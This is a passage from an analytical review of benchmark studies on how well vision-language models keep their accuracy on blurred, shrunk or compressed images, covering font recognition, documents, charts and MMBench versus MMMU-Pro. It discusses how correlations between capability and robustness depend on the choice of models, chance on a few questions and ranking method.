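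Zhou and colleagues' results also support this reading. Most models scored about the same on easy and hard font questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models cannot perceive font properties at all. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 50.3% on the easy questions and 50.0% on the hard ones.

The image-size test may also exaggerate the contrast between models. Shrinking the images to a quarter of their width and height lowered the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 by more than 12 points each, while Qwen's hardly changed. Shrinking an image also shrinks its letters, so 24-point text looks like 6-point text. If the answer key still listed the original size, a model that judged the visible letters correctly would be marked wrong. Gemini's and GPT-5.2's accuracy on font size fell to the 25% chance level, which would account for about half of their total loss.

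GPT-5.2's clean score also varied between runs, from 59.9% in the main test to 53.5% in the robustness test. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the service's responses. They report that mild JPEG compression raised its accuracy to 61.8%. That is 8.3 points above the lower clean score but only 1.9 above the higher one, so the apparent benefit of compression may be mostly chance.

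Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and they differ in much more than their skill with fonts. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment offers a better comparison. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 computer-generated examples raised its score on clean images from 51.1% to 60.8%. Testing the original and fine-tuned versions under the same blur would show whether learning to recognise fonts also makes the model more sensitive to blur. If the fine-tuned version still scored higher on blurred images, the extra skill would be useful even if blur lowered its score by more points.

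### Documents and charts

Guessing contributes little to scores on OCR-Robust because its answers are mostly numbers or short texts that the model has to produce. Plain retention should therefore be a fairer measure there than on multiple-choice tests. The table compares clean accuracy with four scores for the 16 systems that Cheng and colleagues tested directly on images, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately:

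| Score compared with clean accuracy | Text set | Structured set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy in the worst setting | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Average retention | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Worst-case retention | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Points lost in the worst setting | −0.23 | 0.26 |

On the text set, which is mostly documents, more capable models kept a larger share of their accuracy. They also tended to lose slightly fewer points, even though they started with higher accuracy. This is the best evidence in these studies that robustness rises with capability. The correlation between capability and worst-case retention is still 0.68 without the two entries for Gemini 3 Flash, the most robust model.

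On charts, tables and geometry, a model's clean accuracy correlates only weakly (0.20) with the share of it the model keeps in its worst setting, and the result depends heavily on which models are included. The two Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 77% and 78%, but kept only 58% and 62% of it in their worst settings. The correlation rises to 0.63 without them and falls to 0.06 if the two Gemini entries are left out instead.

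Results from the Thinking models suggest that robustness depends on how a model gains capability. Extended reasoning mainly improves calculation, whereas better reading of fine detail could raise both clean accuracy and retention. Clean accuracy combines the two abilities, so two models with the same score may respond very differently to a damaged chart.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that higher capability does not guarantee greater robustness, and GPT-5.2's lower retention than GPT-5.1's supports this. Still, the correlation of 0.77 shows a strong tendency for more capable models to be more robust.

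The 16 systems provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would, because related models tend to succeed or fail together. Seven are Qwen3-VL models or descendants of Qwen models, four are InternVL3.5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash appears twice. Treating all 16 as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.44 to 0.92 for the text set's correlation of 0.77 and −0.33 to 0.63 for the structured set's 0.20, which understate the real uncertainty.

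### Opposite signs in one benchmark

In VLM-RobustBench, the more capable of the nine models tended to be more robust on MMBench's perceptual questions but less robust on MMMU-Pro's expert questions. Robustness was measured by relative corruption error, the share of the image's contribution that corruption removes, so a higher error means lower robustness. This error correlated with clean accuracy at −0.55 on MMBench and 0.60 on MMMU-Pro.

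The disagreement between MMBench and MMMU-Pro disappears when models are scored by mean corruption error, which Saxena and colleagues also report and which depends heavily on accuracy with clean images. This error correlates with clean accuracy at −0.85 on both benchmarks, so the more capable models tended to make fewer mistakes on corrupted images.

Neither of the two opposite correlations is reliable. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, even if the models are independent, and these nine come from only four families. On MMBench, the pattern partly reflects a difference between two families, since the average relative error is 4.2% for the three Qwen3-VL models and 6.7% for the three InternVL3.5 models. Leaving out Qwen3-VL-30B alone weakens the correlation from −0.55 to −0.35.

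On MMMU-Pro, chance in the clean test can create part of the relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy loss under corruption. A model that guesses a few clean questions correctly has a higher clean accuracy and a larger apparent loss. Unlucky guesses lower both, which can make a model look weaker and more robust than it is.

Chance results on a few questions can noticeably change the correlation. Qwen3-VL-4B seemed to do slightly better with corrupted images than with clean ones. If it had answered three more clean questions correctly, its relative corruption error would have been about 5.5% instead of −6.8%, and that change alone would have lowered the correlation across the nine models from 0.60 to 0.47.

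The later version of the benchmark, with 15 models, could make these estimates more stable, but the abstract by Saxena and colleagues gives no results for individual models.

### Ranking capability with another test

Using a separate test to rank the models' capability would remove the effect of luck in the clean score. None of these studies does so, but OCR-Robust and VLM-RobustBench each contain two sets of questions, and either set can stand in for an outside test of the other. The table shows the correlations with capability measured in both ways:

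| Robustness score | Clean accuracy on the same set | Clean accuracy on the other set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worst-case retention, OCR-Robust text | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Worst-case retention, OCR-Robust structured | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Relative corruption error, MMBench | −0.55 | 0.40 |
| Relative corruption error, MMMU-Pro | 0.60 | −0.14 |

The OCR-Robust results keep their direction, and the result for documents remains fairly strong, but both VLM-RobustBench results change sign. The more capable models look less robust on MMBench when ranked by expert knowledge, but more robust when ranked by MMBench itself.

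The nine models in VLM-RobustBench rank differently on its two datasets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, even when the images are clean. The two clean rankings correlate at only 0.15. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, is the best model on MMMU-Pro but third from last on MMBench, where all nine models score within 5.4 points of each other. Any claim that robustness follows general capability in these models therefore needs to specify which ability is being measured.

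A broader public ranking would have a different weakness, because it would also reflect writing, programming and other skills that have little to do with images. If such a ranking put GPT-4o first among the MLLM-IC models and kept the others in their clean-image order, the correlation between capability and accuracy on corrupted images would fall from 0.91 to 0.75, and the correlation between capability and points lost would rise from 0.62 to 0.70. Higher-ranked models would still tend to be more accurate on corrupted images and lose more points, but the ranking would predict that accuracy less well.

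FontBench shows that a model's skill at recognising fonts can differ widely from its general ability. Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship of its generation, scored 52.0% on clean images, almost 15 points below Gemini 3 Flash and less than a point above Qwen3-VL-8B. In a separate test with 15 fonts to choose from, Flash again came first, with 40.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 22.9% and GPT-5.2 with 20.8%. Flash's lead on fonts therefore seems real, but it doesn't show that Flash is more capable overall. Even if the models that recognise fonts best lose the most under blur, the most capable models overall may not.

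Another reported result deserves no weight here because the models, the scores and the definition of robustness behind it are not available. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, robustness correlated only weakly with accuracy on MMRobust-Bench, a benchmark that applied 14 corruptions to seven sets of questions. The paper's reference list dates the benchmark study to 2024 but gives no identifying number, and no study with the listed title appears to be publicly available. A weak correlation would still be plausible.

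When researchers use the same clean questions to rank capability and to measure the loss from corruption, a few lucky answers can make a model look both more capable and more fragile. They could reduce this problem without an outside ranking by splitting the clean questions at random, ranking capability on one half and measuring the loss on the other, then repeating this with many different splits. The result would still depend on the type of question.
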